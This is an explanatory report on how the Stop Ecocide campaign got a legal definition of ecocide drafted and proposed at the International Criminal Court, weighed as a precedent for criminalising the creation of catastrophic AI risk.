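# The Stop Ecocide campaign as a model for criminalising the creation of catastrophic AI risk

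## What are ecocide, Stop Ecocide and norm entrepreneurship?

Ecocide means severe damage to the environment that is also either widespread or long-term. Campaigners want states to make it an international crime, alongside genocide and war crimes, so that the International Criminal Court (ICC) could try the people responsible. The best-known campaign is run by Stop Ecocide International, a small advocacy organisation that Polly Higgins and Jojo Mehta founded in Britain in 2017. Its sister foundation commissioned a legal definition, which an expert panel published in 2021, and in September 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed the crime to the court's members. The campaign is an obvious precedent for people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and who want to make creating that danger a crime. Stop Ecocide had little money, yet governments proposed its crime within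 seven years of its founding. Whether anyone could repeat this depends a good deal on how the court works and how new standards of conduct spread among states.

The Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, protects the natural environment only narrowly, through a provision on war crimes (International Criminal Court, 2021). A commander commits this crime by launching an attack knowing that it will cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment", if that damage is clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The damage must meet all three of the quoted criteria, and the attack must be part of an international armed conflict. The provision therefore does not cover an oil company that poisons a river delta in peacetime or an army that burns forests while fighting rebels in its own country.

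In December 2025 the court's prosecutors adopted a policy that, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), lets them pursue any of the court's existing crimes where it causes serious harm to the environment. The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court* explained that pollution and destruction that displace, injure or kill people may already be crimes under the Statute. But a crime against humanity still requires a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, so ruining an ecosystem is not enough by itself. Stop Ecocide International's *Historic ICC Policy Puts Ecological Harm at the Centre* therefore welcomed the policy as a foundation for a separate crime, not a substitute for one.

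### The court and its reach

The ICC tries four crimes. Genocide is killing or other acts meant to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Crimes against humanity are murder, enslavement, torture and similar acts committed as part of an attack on civilians. War crimes are serious breaches of the laws of armed conflict, and aggression is the launching of an unlawful war by those who control a state.

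The court can try only people, so it could imprison a mining executive but has no jurisdiction over the company. Superiors are also criminally responsible for crimes by subordinates under their effective control if they knew about the crimes, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, and failed to act.

Under Article 30 of the Statute, a person is by default criminally responsible only if they act with intent and knowledge. For a consequence, this means either wanting to cause it or being aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Being aware that a disaster *might* occur is not enough. States may set a lower threshold for a particular crime, because the rule applies "unless otherwise provided". Whether they do so is important for ecocide and would be more important for AI, because few executives want a catastrophe and those who risk one generally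 think it unlikely.

The ICC is also a court of last resort. Under the principle of complementarity, it must turn away a case that a state with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting. Any ecocide prosecutions would therefore take place mostly in national courts, and the Stop Ecocide Foundation's stated aims include national and regional laws as well as the ICC crime.

The court's reach is also limited because neither the United States nor China, where most of the leading AI developers work, is among its 125 member states. The prosecutor can normally act only if the conduct took place on a member's territory or the accused is a member's national, unless the state concerned accepts the court's jurisdiction in that case. The UN Security Council can refer situations in any country, but the United States and China can each veto a referral. The territorial rule would in principle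 let the court try an American who commits one of its crimes inside a member state, but the US government rejects this. It announced sanctions against the court over this question in October 2026, according to *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026).

### How states add a crime

Only a member state may propose an amendment under Article 121 of the Statute, so a group like Stop Ecocide needs one as a sponsor. The sponsor sends its text to the UN Secretary-General, who circulates it to all members. At least three months later, the Assembly of States Parties, through which the members oversee the court and legislate for it, decides by a majority of those present and voting whether to take up the proposal. Adoption then requires consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds majority of all members. With 125 members, that is 84 votes, and abstaining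 or staying away has the same effect as voting no.

Even then, the new crime does not bind a member until one year after that member deposits its own ratification. Most amendments to the Statute take effect for every member once seven-eighths have ratified, but a change to the list of crimes or their definitions applies only to the members that accept it. If a member does not accept the change, the court may not try the new crime when that member's nationals commit it or when it is committed on that member's territory. A country with a large mining industry could therefore vote to make ecocide a crime but never ratify the amendment, and the court could not try its executives for ecocide or anyone for ecocide at its mines.

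Oddly, the treaty's exemption protects members that decline to accept the crime but does not mention non-members. On a plain reading, nationals of non-members could therefore face trial for ecocide committed in a country that has accepted the crime. States explicitly closed this gap when they wrote the rules for aggression, and they could do so again.

Aggression is also the best guide to how long the process takes. The members adopted the amendment on aggression in Kampala in June 2010. The court could not use it until 30 states had accepted it and the members had made a further decision, which they could not do before 2017. The Assembly of States Parties' *Rome Statute and other agreements* lists 49 acceptances, well under half the membership. Aggression also had a head start over ecocide, because it was on the original list of crimes in 1998 and needed only a definition.

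The court is in a poor position to take on new work. ABC News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026) described an American campaign, announced in July 2026, to press members to withdraw. Five had announced their departure within a year: Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Venezuela and Chad. The court had also removed its chief prosecutor. The Assembly moved its 2026 session from New York to The Hague because of "limitations on participation", including American sanctions on the court's officials and visa restrictions on delegates (International Criminal Court, *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties*, 2026). The move also cut the session from eleven days to eight, according to *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026). As a result, governments that support the court have presumably had less time to work on ecocide law.

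### Who runs Stop Ecocide

Higgins was a British barrister who spent the last decade of her life trying to make ecocide a crime. In 2010 she submitted a definition to the UN's International Law Commission, as Stop Ecocide International's *Polly Higgins* recounts. The definition covered extensive damage to a territory's ecosystems that severely diminishes the inhabitants' peaceful enjoyment of it. For years she worked almost alone. The company that she and Mehta set up in 2017, first called Ecological Defence Integrity Ltd, turned her effort into a public campaign to make ecocide a crime at the ICC. Higgins died of cancer in April 2019, and Mehta has led the organisation since.

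Stop Ecocide now consists of two legal bodies. Stop Ecocide International, a British non-profit company, directs strategy, policy and communications. The Stop Ecocide Foundation, which Mehta and colleagues established in Amsterdam on 28 November 2019, raises and distributes money and commissions projects, most importantly the expert panel. The foundation is a public benefit organisation under Dutch tax law, which makes giving to it cheaper for donors. Mehta is chief executive of the company and chairs the foundation, whose board members are unpaid.

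The campaign's income is small. The Stop Ecocide Foundation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records income of €352,535, down from €414,816 the year before, and a budget of €354,000 for 2025. Of the 2024 income, €53,040 went through a trust fund for work directly tied to changing the law, such as drafting legal texts, lobbying diplomats and supporting climate-vulnerable states. The foundation is the movement's main fundraiser but not necessarily its only one, so the two bodies together may have had somewhat more.

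Stop Ecocide International lists about 25 people in working roles, from chief executive to student ambassador lead, but does not distinguish employees from contractors or part-timers. Its income is too small to pay 25 full salaries. The foundation moved all its paid contractors to the British company in January 2024. The campaign also has volunteer groups in more than 45 countries and a long list of advisers. One of the company's directors is Odo Tevi, whom Vanuatu appointed as its ambassador to the United Nations in 2014. This gives the campaign an unusually direct link to a government.

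### How a norm spreads

Political scientists call people like Higgins and Mehta norm entrepreneurs. A norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors of a certain kind, here states, and a norm entrepreneur is a person or group that tries to get states to adopt a new one. The standard account, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), argues that successful norms pass through a life cycle of emergence, cascade and internalisation.

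Their model norm entrepreneur is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was transformed by coming upon the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found the organisation that became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and helped promote the first Geneva Convention, a treaty under which armies treat the wounded and medical staff as neutrals. Commanders were used to regarding captured medics and their supplies as spoils of war, so Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them that they could give this up and still pursue their war aims.

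During emergence, norm entrepreneurs rely mainly on persuasion. They name a problem and frame it in moral terms, as the word "ecocide" does by echoing "genocide". They also need an organisation to work from and, eventually, the support of states. Finnemore and Sikkink found that in most cases a norm must also enter international rules or institutions before it can spread widely, because this settles what counts as a violation and how states should respond. This partly explains why a campaign would spend its early money on a definition. Votes for women were an exception, spreading around the world with little support from international rules or institutions.

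In a cascade, states adopt the norm quickly, largely because others have. Their leaders want to conform, to look legitimate abroad and to think well of themselves, and domestic pressure matters less. Women's suffrage spread slowly at first. After the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848, an early women's rights meeting in New York State, it took until 1930 for twenty countries to give women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years, some of them without any suffrage movement at home. The cycle ends with internalisation, when people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

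A norm moves from emergence to cascade at a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink estimated that norms rarely tip before about a third of all states have adopted them. Today that would mean roughly 65 of the 193 members of the United Nations, or 42 if one counts only members of the ICC. It also matters which states adopt the norm, since some are "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain were critical to banning landmines because they produced them, whereas a country that neither made nor used them was not. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. Not every critical state has to join, and the landmine ban spread although the United States refused to sign. Margarita Petrova argues that some norms even spread *because* great powers oppose them.

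Finnemore and Sikkink offered the one-third figure as a tentative hypothesis, acknowledged that nobody had a theory of why norms tip, and noted that many never do. They also drew it from suffrage and landmines, two campaigns that succeeded. The figure is therefore better evidence that a campaign with ten supporting states is still at an early stage than that a campaign with seventy will win. Their model is also little help in explaining organised resistance. *The Normative Influence of Climate Movements on the UNFCCC COP Negotiations* (Samuel, 2025), a study of the UN climate talks that includes ecocide among its cases, gives resistance more weight. It pairs the states that champion a norm with "antipreneurs", such as powerful actors dependent on fossil fuels, who work to block it.

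### Deterrence and expressive effect

A norm can exist even if not everyone obeys it. When the United States kept its landmines in Korea, it felt obliged to explain why, which Finnemore and Sikkink took as a sign that the norm against landmines had force. Advocates of a new crime often hope to create a norm with similar force. Symbolic criminalisation means making something a crime mainly to mark it as wrong, with little prospect of frequent prosecution. Making ecocide a crime at the ICC would very probably be symbolic in this sense, because the court could reach so few people.

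Such a law might still change behaviour in two ways. The first is deterrence, which depends on how likely and how severe punishment is. Roughly, if an executive faces a probability *p* of conviction and a penalty equivalent to a loss *S*, the law deters when *p* × *S* is larger than the gain from the act. For a crime that nobody prosecutes, *p* is close to zero. The second is an expressive effect, which comes from the law's moral judgement rather than fear of punishment, so it can persist even when *p* is tiny. For example, an engineer might turn down a job because the law now classes the work with atrocities. In practice the two effects are hard to tell apart. A bank that refuses a loan to the same project may share the engineer's moral objection, or it may expect prosecutions to become more common.

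An AI risk crime is a proposed offence of causing a catastrophe through AI or recklessly risking one. It would normally have to be an endangerment offence, which a person commits by creating a danger whether or not harm follows, as with drunk driving, because a large enough catastrophe might leave no court to hear the case. Ecocide campaigners can show legislators dead rivers and burnt forests, whereas advocates of an AI risk crime have to ask them to punish people whose conduct has not yet done harm on that scale. At the ICC, advocates would first need states to relax the default rule that the accused must have known the harm would occur.

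## How did a small foundation get a legal definition of ecocide written?

Lawyers had written at least five definitions of ecocide by 2020, but none had become international law. Richard Falk, an American legal scholar appalled by the use of herbicides in the Vietnam War, drafted a convention in 1973 that dealt mostly with military operations. In 1991 the International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts treaties, wrote a one-sentence definition of a crime of wilful and severe damage to the environment. It dropped the crime in 1996 without explanation, according to *Ecocide as an atrocity crime*, and the Rome Statute included only a narrow war crime of environmental damage. The campaign already had a definition by Higgins, but her successors decided to replace it.

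### Why the campaign wanted a new text

Higgins's definition had weaknesses as criminal law. It covered the loss of ecosystems "by human agency or by other causes", which, read literally, included volcanic eruptions, for which nobody could be prosecuted. She also initially proposed strict liability, under which a prosecutor need not prove anything about the defendant's state of mind. Many countries use strict liability for pollution offences, but Killean argues in *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?*, a contribution to an expert debate in May 2026, that it is hard to justify in an international system that imposes heavy stigma and severe penalties. Higgins switched to recklessness or negligence in 2016. JURIST's *The Proposed Definition of "Ecocide"* recounts that other critics invoked state sovereignty and the principle of legality, which requires a criminal law to define clearly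 what it forbids.

Her draft had done well in a mock trial at the UK Supreme Court in 2011, but by 2020 the campaign had to satisfy legislators and diplomats. Vanuatu and the Maldives had asked the ICC's members in December 2019 to consider a crime of ecocide. According to Stop Ecocide International, members of parliament from Sweden's governing parties, the Social Democrats and the Greens, asked the foundation for a definition and a draft amendment in July 2020. In Stop Ecocide International's *Top international lawyers to draft definition of "Ecocide"* (2020), Mehta said the foundation commissioned a new text because, although people already understood the general idea, parliamentarians weighing a proposal to the ICC needed wording that was "both clear and legally robust".

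Charles Jalloh, who sat on the panel, gave a slightly different account in the Center on National Security's *The Global Crime of Ecocide* (2021). He traced the idea to the foundation's talks with states, especially Pacific islands, after the Maldives' appeal. Both accounts may well be true, and in either case the foundation could present itself as answering a request instead of pressing its own text on governments. However, the Swedish request came from individual MPs, not the government, so it committed nobody.

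Some of the legal groundwork already existed. On 29 February 2020 scholars and practitioners met at the Promise Institute for Human Rights, at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The institute's *Report of the Expert Workshop on International Criminal Law* (2020) records that they thought a new convention or a protocol to the Paris climate agreement less feasible than amending the Rome Statute. The easiest amendments would have extended the existing war crime to civil wars or added environmental destruction to the list of crimes against humanity. Participants also sketched a separate crime, as Article 8 *ter*, that would reuse the International Law Commission's wording from 1991.

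They agreed that stressing the harm environmental damage does to people would help both legally and strategically. They also discussed how to separate criminal destruction from activities that governments permit and regulate, perhaps by weighing harm against benefit. One warning was that a crime too narrow to cover climate change would lose the support of small island states. According to the Promise Institute for Human Rights, its working group later worked with the foundation's panel. The institute's executive director, Kate Mackintosh, became one of the panel's two deputy chairs, and UCLA law students helped with the work.

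### How the foundation assembled the panel

Mehta asked Philippe Sands, a barrister and professor at University College London, to chair the panel. He had worked on environmental law since the 1980s and had written a well-known book on the origins of genocide and crimes against humanity as legal concepts. Sands told Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, that the invitation came "out of the blue" and that he had been neither for nor against making ecocide a crime. He thought the campaign wanted someone sympathetic but pragmatic, "a realo, rather than a fundi", in the slang of the German Greens.

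Sands was keen to share the chair with a woman who was not white. His first co-chair was Florence Mumba, a Zambian judge at the Khmer Rouge tribunal, but she withdrew in December 2020 for personal reasons. Dior Fall Sow, a Senegalese jurist and former prosecutor, took her place.

The foundation chose the other members for legal expertise and geographical diversity. Tuiloma Neroni Slade of Samoa had been an ICC judge, and Alex Whiting of Harvard had coordinated prosecutions at the court. Jalloh, a professor from Sierra Leone, belonged to the International Law Commission. Christina Voigt taught environmental law in Oslo, Syeda Rizwana Hasan ran an association of environmental lawyers in Bangladesh, and Pablo Fajardo had fought Chevron over oil pollution in the Ecuadorean Amazon. Richard Rogers, the second deputy chair, and Rodrigo Lledó of Chile both worked in international criminal justice.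 The twelfth member, the French jurist Valérie Cabanes, already sat on Stop Ecocide's advisory board.

The foundation announced the panel in November 2020, days before the 75th anniversary of the opening of the Nuremberg trials, and Sands was due to speak at the commemoration in the original courtroom. Jalloh said the foundation asked how one might define ecocide under the Rome Statute and which amendments this would require. This was a narrow task, since the panel did not have to design a separate treaty, and Jalloh thought only states could decide whether the court should take on a new crime at all.

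Between January and June 2021 the members held five remote sessions, while smaller groups researched and drafted parts of the text. Outside experts helped, and a public consultation drew hundreds of ideas from lawyers, economists, politicians, young people, and faith and indigenous groups. Sands had pushed for the consultation, partly because it turned up unexpected ideas and partly because everyone who took part then had "an interest in the outcome". He also recalled that all the respondents favoured doing something, which suggests that the consultation was more useful for gaining supporters than for learning what a mining company or a sceptical government would object to.

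The panel reached consensus in June and presented its definition at an online press conference on 22 June 2021.

### The elements of the crime

The definition covers "unlawful or wanton acts" by a person who knows of a "substantial likelihood" that they will cause "severe and either widespread or long-term ...". The Stop Ecocide Foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021) explains what each element means.

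The potential damage must be severe, meaning "very serious adverse changes, disruption or harm to any element of the environment", and either widespread or long-term. The panel took these three terms from two 1970s treaties and chose a midpoint between them. One is the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), which bans manipulating the environment as a weapon. The other is the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which contains the test that the ICC's existing environmental war crime follows.

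| Text | Damage required | "Widespread" | "Long-term" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENMOD (1976) | Any one of the three | Several hundred square kilometres | Several months or a season |
| First Additional Protocol (1977) | All three | Thousands of square kilometres | Decades |
| Expert panel (2021) | Severe, plus one of the other two | Beyond a limited area, across a border, or affecting a whole ecosystem, a species or many people | Irreversible, or beyond natural recovery within a reasonable time |

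The panel avoided numerical thresholds because a minimum area might exclude a disaster that harmed thousands of people in one city, and because damage to the climate has no definable area.

Besides being likely to cause damage on this scale, the act must be unlawful or wanton, because housing developments and transport links can also do severe and lasting damage. An act is unlawful if it breaks national or international law. The panel considered counting only breaches of international law, but found that international law contains few outright prohibitions and leaves most environmental protection to national legislation. A legal act can still be wanton if the person committing it recklessly disregards damage "clearly excessive in relation to the social and economic benefits anticipated".

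The accused must also know about the danger, so someone who ought to have known but did not would be innocent. Most judges and commentators read the Rome Statute's default rule as requiring awareness that the harm is nearly certain. The panel thought this too narrow and chose recklessness, or *dolus eventualis* in continental law, which roughly means foreseeing a harm and going ahead regardless.

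Suppose a mining company stores toxic waste behind a dam, and its engineers tell the chief executive that the dam will probably fail and poison an entire river system. If the dam violates safety law and she keeps it in use, she commits ecocide. If the dam is legal, a prosecutor must also show that she recklessly disregarded damage far out of proportion to the benefits of the mine. Under the default rule, which requires near certainty, she could argue that the engineers told her only that the dam would probably fail.

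She would be guilty even if the dam held, because the panel wrote ecocide as an endangerment offence. The panel cited two precedents in the Statute. A commander commits the environmental war crime by launching the attack, whether or not the expected damage follows, and a person can commit genocide without succeeding in destroying the group.

The panel's wording might be too narrow for an AI risk crime. The panel put no number on "substantial", so a court would have to decide whether a one-in-twenty chance of an enormous disaster counts. Christopher Lentz, a law lecturer at the University of Chicago who took part in the same debate as Killean, noted that because the crime covers endangerment, the text allows a conviction where the environment has suffered no damage. He expects some states to find this and other new features too broad.

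### Drafting for governments

Sands thought the panel would have failed if governments could not reasonably consider adding its text to the Rome Statute. He said international law is deeply conservative, and a definition that did not build on something earlier would probably be "dead on arrival". The panel therefore borrowed wherever it could. Its text follows the layout of the article on crimes against humanity, which sets out the crime in the first paragraph and defines terms in the second. The word "wanton" comes from a war crime of destroying property. The weighing of harm against benefit resembles the test for attacks that damage the environment, but with social and economic benefits in place of military advantage. In *Ecocide as a fifth international crime* (2023), Voigt later listed the "use of familiar concepts" among the drafters' choices. A government lawyer would recognise most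 of the phrases, which makes it harder to dismiss the text as an activist's invention.

The word "ecocide" was partly a campaigning choice. Sands said that in Stop Ecocide's market research, the public seemed to respond to "ecocide" but much less to an "environmental crime against humanity". The name created a legal difficulty because it echoes "genocide", which requires an intent to destroy a group, and hardly anyone sets out to destroy nature. He resolved this by giving ecocide the "clothing" of genocide but contents closer to those of a crime against humanity.

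The definition is also short, at 165 words in English. The panel chose not to list forbidden acts, unlike a 2015 draft convention by Laurent Neyret and colleagues, which named radioactive releases and waste disposal among others. Sands worried that a list would imply that anything left out was acceptable. He told Inside Climate News that the panel also didn't want any country to feel targeted by an example (*In a Growing Campaign to Criminalize Widespread Environmental Destruction*). A short text is easy to quote and translate, and the campaign soon had versions in eleven other languages, including Arabic, Swahili and Lingala. But judges would have to work out what counts as ecocide. Killean would add some examples to the general definition to give potential defendants clearer warning.

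The panel presented its work as amendments to the Statute, with a new paragraph for the preamble, a new entry in the list of crimes and a new Article 8 *ter*. (*Ter* is Latin for "three times" and marks the second article inserted after Article 8. The first, Article 8 *bis*, covers aggression.) A state sponsoring an amendment has to supply the text, and it could now copy the panel's. The package did not include changes to the court's rules of procedure or its more detailed Elements of Crimes, which might also be needed.

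Finally, the definition leaves room for lawful business. Mehta told the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs (*Criminalizing Ecocide*) that it does not prohibit industrial fishing or mining but sets a level of harm that nobody should exceed. She considered this a key reason for what she called the rapid acceptance of ecocide law, because it avoided "alienating any sector". She also said that few countries openly opposed the idea. Mehta is not a neutral judge of her own campaign, but an industry would presumably lobby harder against a law that made its ordinary work a crime.

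### What a panel gives a campaign, and what it costs

The first benefit was authority. A small foundation could not plausibly tell governments how to amend the Rome Statute, but a former ICC judge, a former ICC prosecutor and a member of the International Law Commission could at least expect a hearing. David Scheffer, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the Statute, told Inside Climate News that the definition was an "impressive work product". Sands also attracted press attention, and was surprised that Time and The Economist were interested in the subject.

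After June 2021 the campaign could also ask politicians to endorse a specific legal text, which committed them to more than saying that destroying nature is wrong. Samuel Cogolati, a Belgian Green MP, told Inside Climate News that ecocide had gone from a "slogan" to something grounded in law, and that he would put a resolution using the definition to a parliamentary committee the following week. The foundation was already approaching governments, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Legal Definition of Ecocide Completed* (2021). Several states and parliaments have since drawn on the wording.

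A panel also puts some distance between the text and the activists who want it. A diplomat can discuss a proposal by Sands and Sow without seeming to join a protest movement. The distance was modest here, since Mehta convened the panel, one member was an adviser to the campaign, and the commentary honours Higgins by name. Lledó has since become Stop Ecocide's director for the Americas.

In return, the campaign gave up some control. Even Sands, the chair, did not get everything he wanted. He told the New Statesman in February 2021 that he would be "extremely disappointed" by a definition even significantly based on protecting humans. The final text does not require harm to people, but it counts "grave impacts on human life" as severe damage and asks courts to consider economic benefits. A campaign can hardly rewrite a definition that twelve eminent lawyers have agreed on without losing the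 authority it sought from them. It also bears the risk that the lawyers have misjudged what governments will accept, in which case "the whole thing could go bust", according to Nancy Combs, an expert in international criminal law.

The panel's narrow task also had a drawback. Jelena Aparac argued in a Völkerrechtsblog symposium on the draft that the drafters only partially addressed environmental destruction because they set aside the responsibility of companies. Jalloh recalled that some large states had refused to put companies under the ICC's jurisdiction when they negotiated the Statute. Including companies would have meant changing the court as well as adding a crime. Some participants at the UCLA workshop thought prosecuting individual business leaders might deter just as well.

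### Objections to the drafters and the text

Winter (2023) gives the fullest critique of the panel in *Stop Ecocide International's Blueprint for Ecocide Is Compromised by Anthropocentrism*. He supports a crime of ecocide but thinks the wrong people wrote it. In his view, the panel was in effect a "sub-committee" of a campaigning organisation, with no standing among states, so it weakened the crime in advance to make it palatable. He would prefer the International Law Commission to try again.

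Panel member Jalloh described the definition as a starting point for states, and fellow member Sands said he was aiming for a serious debate, not inclusion in the Statute. Sands acknowledged that the drafters were "an elite group" and presented the consultation as a way of opening up the process. This does not fully answer Winter's criticism, because the foundation still chose the drafters. But states remain free to reject or rewrite the text, and the Commission's record on ecocide is poor. The UN General Assembly elects the Commission's members, so they have more standing than the panel but are not obviously freer to be bold.

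Winter objects more broadly that the text puts human interests first. Governments could keep destructive acts lawful by weakening their own legislation, and poor countries competing for investment might be tempted to do so. The test for wanton acts weighs damage to nature against benefits to people. Those benefits are usually visible at once, while the damage may take years to appear or fall on another country. He quotes the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller: "Either the environment exists to serve humans or it doesn't." Hamilton (2025) makes the related argument that the definition would reinforce an artificial separation between people and nature.

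Some of this criticism goes too far. Severe harm to "any element of the environment" can count as ecocide even if it doesn't harm humans. Winter writes that damage would generally have to harm humans to count, but he concedes that parts of nature with no human use could qualify. The weighing of benefits also applies only to wanton acts, so a company that breaks the law while knowingly risking such damage could not defend itself by pointing to the jobs it created. The objection is strongest where national law permits the destruction, because the benefits test could then excuse a great deal.

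Darryl Robinson, a scholar of international criminal law, defends the panel on this point. In Stop Ecocide International's *Experts must confront challenging aspects of defining ecocide*, he argues that the crime needs a "wrongfulness requirement" to pick out the most irresponsible conduct. Food production is necessary but does great ecological damage. Without such a requirement, the law could criminalise farmers and engineers building cleaner transport. Voigt has added that the panel did not want to "leapfrog" national law, partly because this would tighten the rules most in poorer countries.

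Killean would replace "clearly excessive" with a less demanding test and consider an absolute ban on the worst harms, such as destroying a unique ecosystem or driving a species to extinction. Courts would weigh benefits only for lesser damage. This seems closer to what most people mean by ecocide, but it would give governments more to object to. Voigt defended the panel by arguing that a definition centred wholly on nature would have sent a stronger signal but might have been less likely to be adopted. Winter expects the panel's compromise to fail anyway, because it is too weak for states that want to stop environmental destruction and too strong for those that do not.

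## How did the campaign win parliaments and find states to propose the crime?

The campaign had political support before its expert panel defined ecocide. Vanuatu and the Maldives raised ecocide at the ICC in December 2019, and the European Parliament backed the idea in January and May 2021. The panel published its definition that June, giving these supporters a text to copy. But only an ICC member state can propose an amendment to the Rome Statute, so motions, celebrities and press coverage helped mainly by making it easier for a government to propose one.

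### What counts as support

Campaigns tend to count very different kinds of support together. *No Climate Justice Without Enforceable Law* (Maddrick, 2024) lists 35 countries where parliament or government had discussed ecocide on the public record. The list covers petitions, white papers and parliamentary questions as well as bills, so a question from one member of parliament could put a country on it. End Ecocide on Earth, a citizens' movement that works closely with Stop Ecocide, counts 29 countries that have publicly supported "exploring" the crime, but only three countries had proposed it by November 2024.

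| Kind of support | Example | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary motion or resolution | European Parliament, January 2021 | Usually nothing in law. The government may ignore it. |
| Party policy, often adopted at a party congress | The Belgian Greens' support for an ecocide crime | At most the party's own politicians, until the party changes its mind. |
| Government statement | Vanuatu and the Maldives, December 2019 | No particular action, though a later vote against would be embarrassing. |
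| Formal proposal | Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa, September 2024 | The sponsors must defend a specific text. Other states need not support it. |

Introducing a bill commits only the legislators who introduce it, although the bill would bind the whole country if it passed. Even states that formally propose an amendment at the ICC are not obliged to ratify it.

### Two speeches in The Hague

Vanuatu's interest goes back at least to 2018, when its foreign minister, Ralph Regenvanu, spoke of ecocide law as a response to the climate crisis. Odo Tevi, its UN ambassador, recounted this in the Pacific Islands News Association's report *Vanuatu pushes ICC to recognise ecocide as international crime* (2024). In 2019 Vanuatu hosted a meeting in its capital, Port Vila, to raise awareness of the ICC in the Pacific. Kiribati joined the ICC that November, which Stop Ecocide International's *Vanuatu calls for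 international criminal court to seriously consider recognising crime of ecocide* linked to the meeting. If that link is right, the meeting mattered a good deal, because Kiribati's vote in the Assembly of States Parties counts as much as Germany's.

At the Assembly's session that December, Vanuatu hosted a side event, an unofficial meeting alongside the main conference, with the company Higgins and Mehta had founded and three other organisations. John Licht, a Vanuatuan ambassador, chaired it. Officials from Tuvalu and Kiribati spoke, and Mehta held a discussion with three lawyers, Richard Rogers, Rodrigo Lledó and Valérie Cabanes (Bakkum, 2019, *ASP18 Side Event*). All three lawyers joined the expert panel a year later.

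Soon after the side event, Licht told the full Assembly that an amendment could make ecocide a crime, and said, "We believe this radical idea merits serious discussion." The Maldives went slightly further, declaring that "the time is ripe to consider an amendment", according to a government press release in Stop Ecocide International's *Maldives calls for a fifth international crime of ecocide*. *Maldives calls to criminalize ecocide at the Hague court* (Adam, 2019) reported that its speaker was Ahmed Saleem, an MP who chaired the parliamentary committee on climate change, rather than a diplomat. Legislators who care about an issue can sometimes speak for their whole country, especially if it is small.

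In these speeches, Vanuatu and the Maldives asked members only to "engage in dialogue", as quoted in Inside Climate News' *A Plea to Make Widespread Environmental Damage an International Crime*. The Assembly had no text to vote on, and neither government had promised to supply one. The Maldives did not sponsor the proposal that came later. People sometimes mistake the speeches for proposals. For example, Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Rome Statute of the International Crime Court*, an entry in a database of environmental law, dates Vanuatu's formal proposal to 3 December 2019.

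Still, the speeches let the campaign tell other governments that two states had already taken up the idea, and they gave the foundation a reason to commission a definition.

### Votes that cost governments little

The European Parliament voted in January 2021 to urge the EU and its member states to promote ecocide as a crime under the Rome Statute. In May it adopted two reports that each contained a paragraph on ecocide. In the first, on companies' liability for environmental damage, it asked the European Commission to examine ecocide's relevance to EU law and diplomacy. In the second, on climate change and human rights, it encouraged the EU and its member states to "pave the way" for negotiations at the ICC.

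Adding a paragraph to a report that will pass anyway takes much less effort than winning a vote on a new crime, but it does need a persistent insider. End Ecocide on Earth says that Marie Toussaint, a Green member of the parliament, had long argued for the request to the Commission. She also coordinates an international alliance of parliamentarians who favour ecocide law.

These votes committed nobody to act. The EU is not a member of the ICC, so the parliament was in effect advising 27 governments that could ignore it. Its advice was also mild, since a government could study the crime or pave the way for negotiations without supporting an amendment. The votes probably helped most in national politics, where an MP could now present ecocide as an idea the European Parliament had endorsed.

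In France, supporters of ecocide law put their case to a citizens' assembly. According to End Ecocide on Earth, 99.3% of its participants recommended making ecocide a crime in France. President Emmanuel Macron declined to accept their wording but promised to champion the crime internationally, and became the first G7 leader to support it. However, France did not join the proposal in 2024.

Once the panel had published its text, legislators could copy it. Within weeks, a proposed amendment to Britain's Environment Bill, then before the House of Lords, included the full definition (Common Dreams, 2021). The bill became law without the amendment. Even a failed amendment makes a minister respond and puts the wording on the parliamentary record for the next attempt. Maddrick also lists Chile, Lledó's home country, among the countries that have discussed ecocide law.

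Belgium went further than most. Its Green party introduced a bill, and in December 2021 Belgian MPs voted by a large majority for a resolution like the one Samuel Cogolati had promised when the definition came out. It called on Belgium to support the crime at the ICC, add ecocide to its own penal code and form a coalition of willing countries. Parliament approved the new penal code in February 2024. Yet when Vanuatu presented its ecocide proposal to ICC members that September, Belgium was not a sponsor, although it presented its own amendment on war crimes at the same meeting. Winning over parliament had not been enough to secure Belgium's sponsorship.

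### Branches, endorsers and side events

Stop Ecocide recruits supporters cheaply by working through existing organisations. Its Australian branch belongs to the Australian Earth Laws Alliance, which raises its own donations and runs a working group on ecocide law. In its early years, the campaign raised money by inviting members of the public to declare themselves "Earth Protectors" and pay into its trust fund. This also gave people who could not lobby diplomats a way to take part.

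The drawback of independent branches is that they can develop their own priorities. The Dutch branch has since become a separate organisation, EcoJustice, and addressed the Assembly in its own name in December 2025. In that speech, it wholeheartedly supported the ICC prosecutors' plan to pursue environmental damage through existing crimes (EcoJustice, 2025).

By July 2021 the campaign's supporters included Pope Francis and Greta Thunberg. Common Dreams counted articles in more than 100 publications in the week after the definition of ecocide appeared. Maddrick also lists faith groups, youth groups and networks of businesses and investors as supporters. An endorsement from the Pope might reassure a conservative Catholic legislator who would distrust one from Greenpeace. Mehta told GJIA that the organisation stays strictly neutral in politics so that it can talk to all states, and that it reports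 what they say without taking positions itself.

The campaign sought a wide range of audiences around the time of the proposal. Stop Ecocide International's *In the media* describes a dress project with the designer Lucy Tammam that appeared at London Fashion Week three days after the submission. The campaign also planned events at New York Climate Week and two UN environmental conferences, and meetings for parliamentarians in English, French and Spanish. At about the same time, an Ipsos survey found that 72% of people across G20 countries supported making ecocide a crime.

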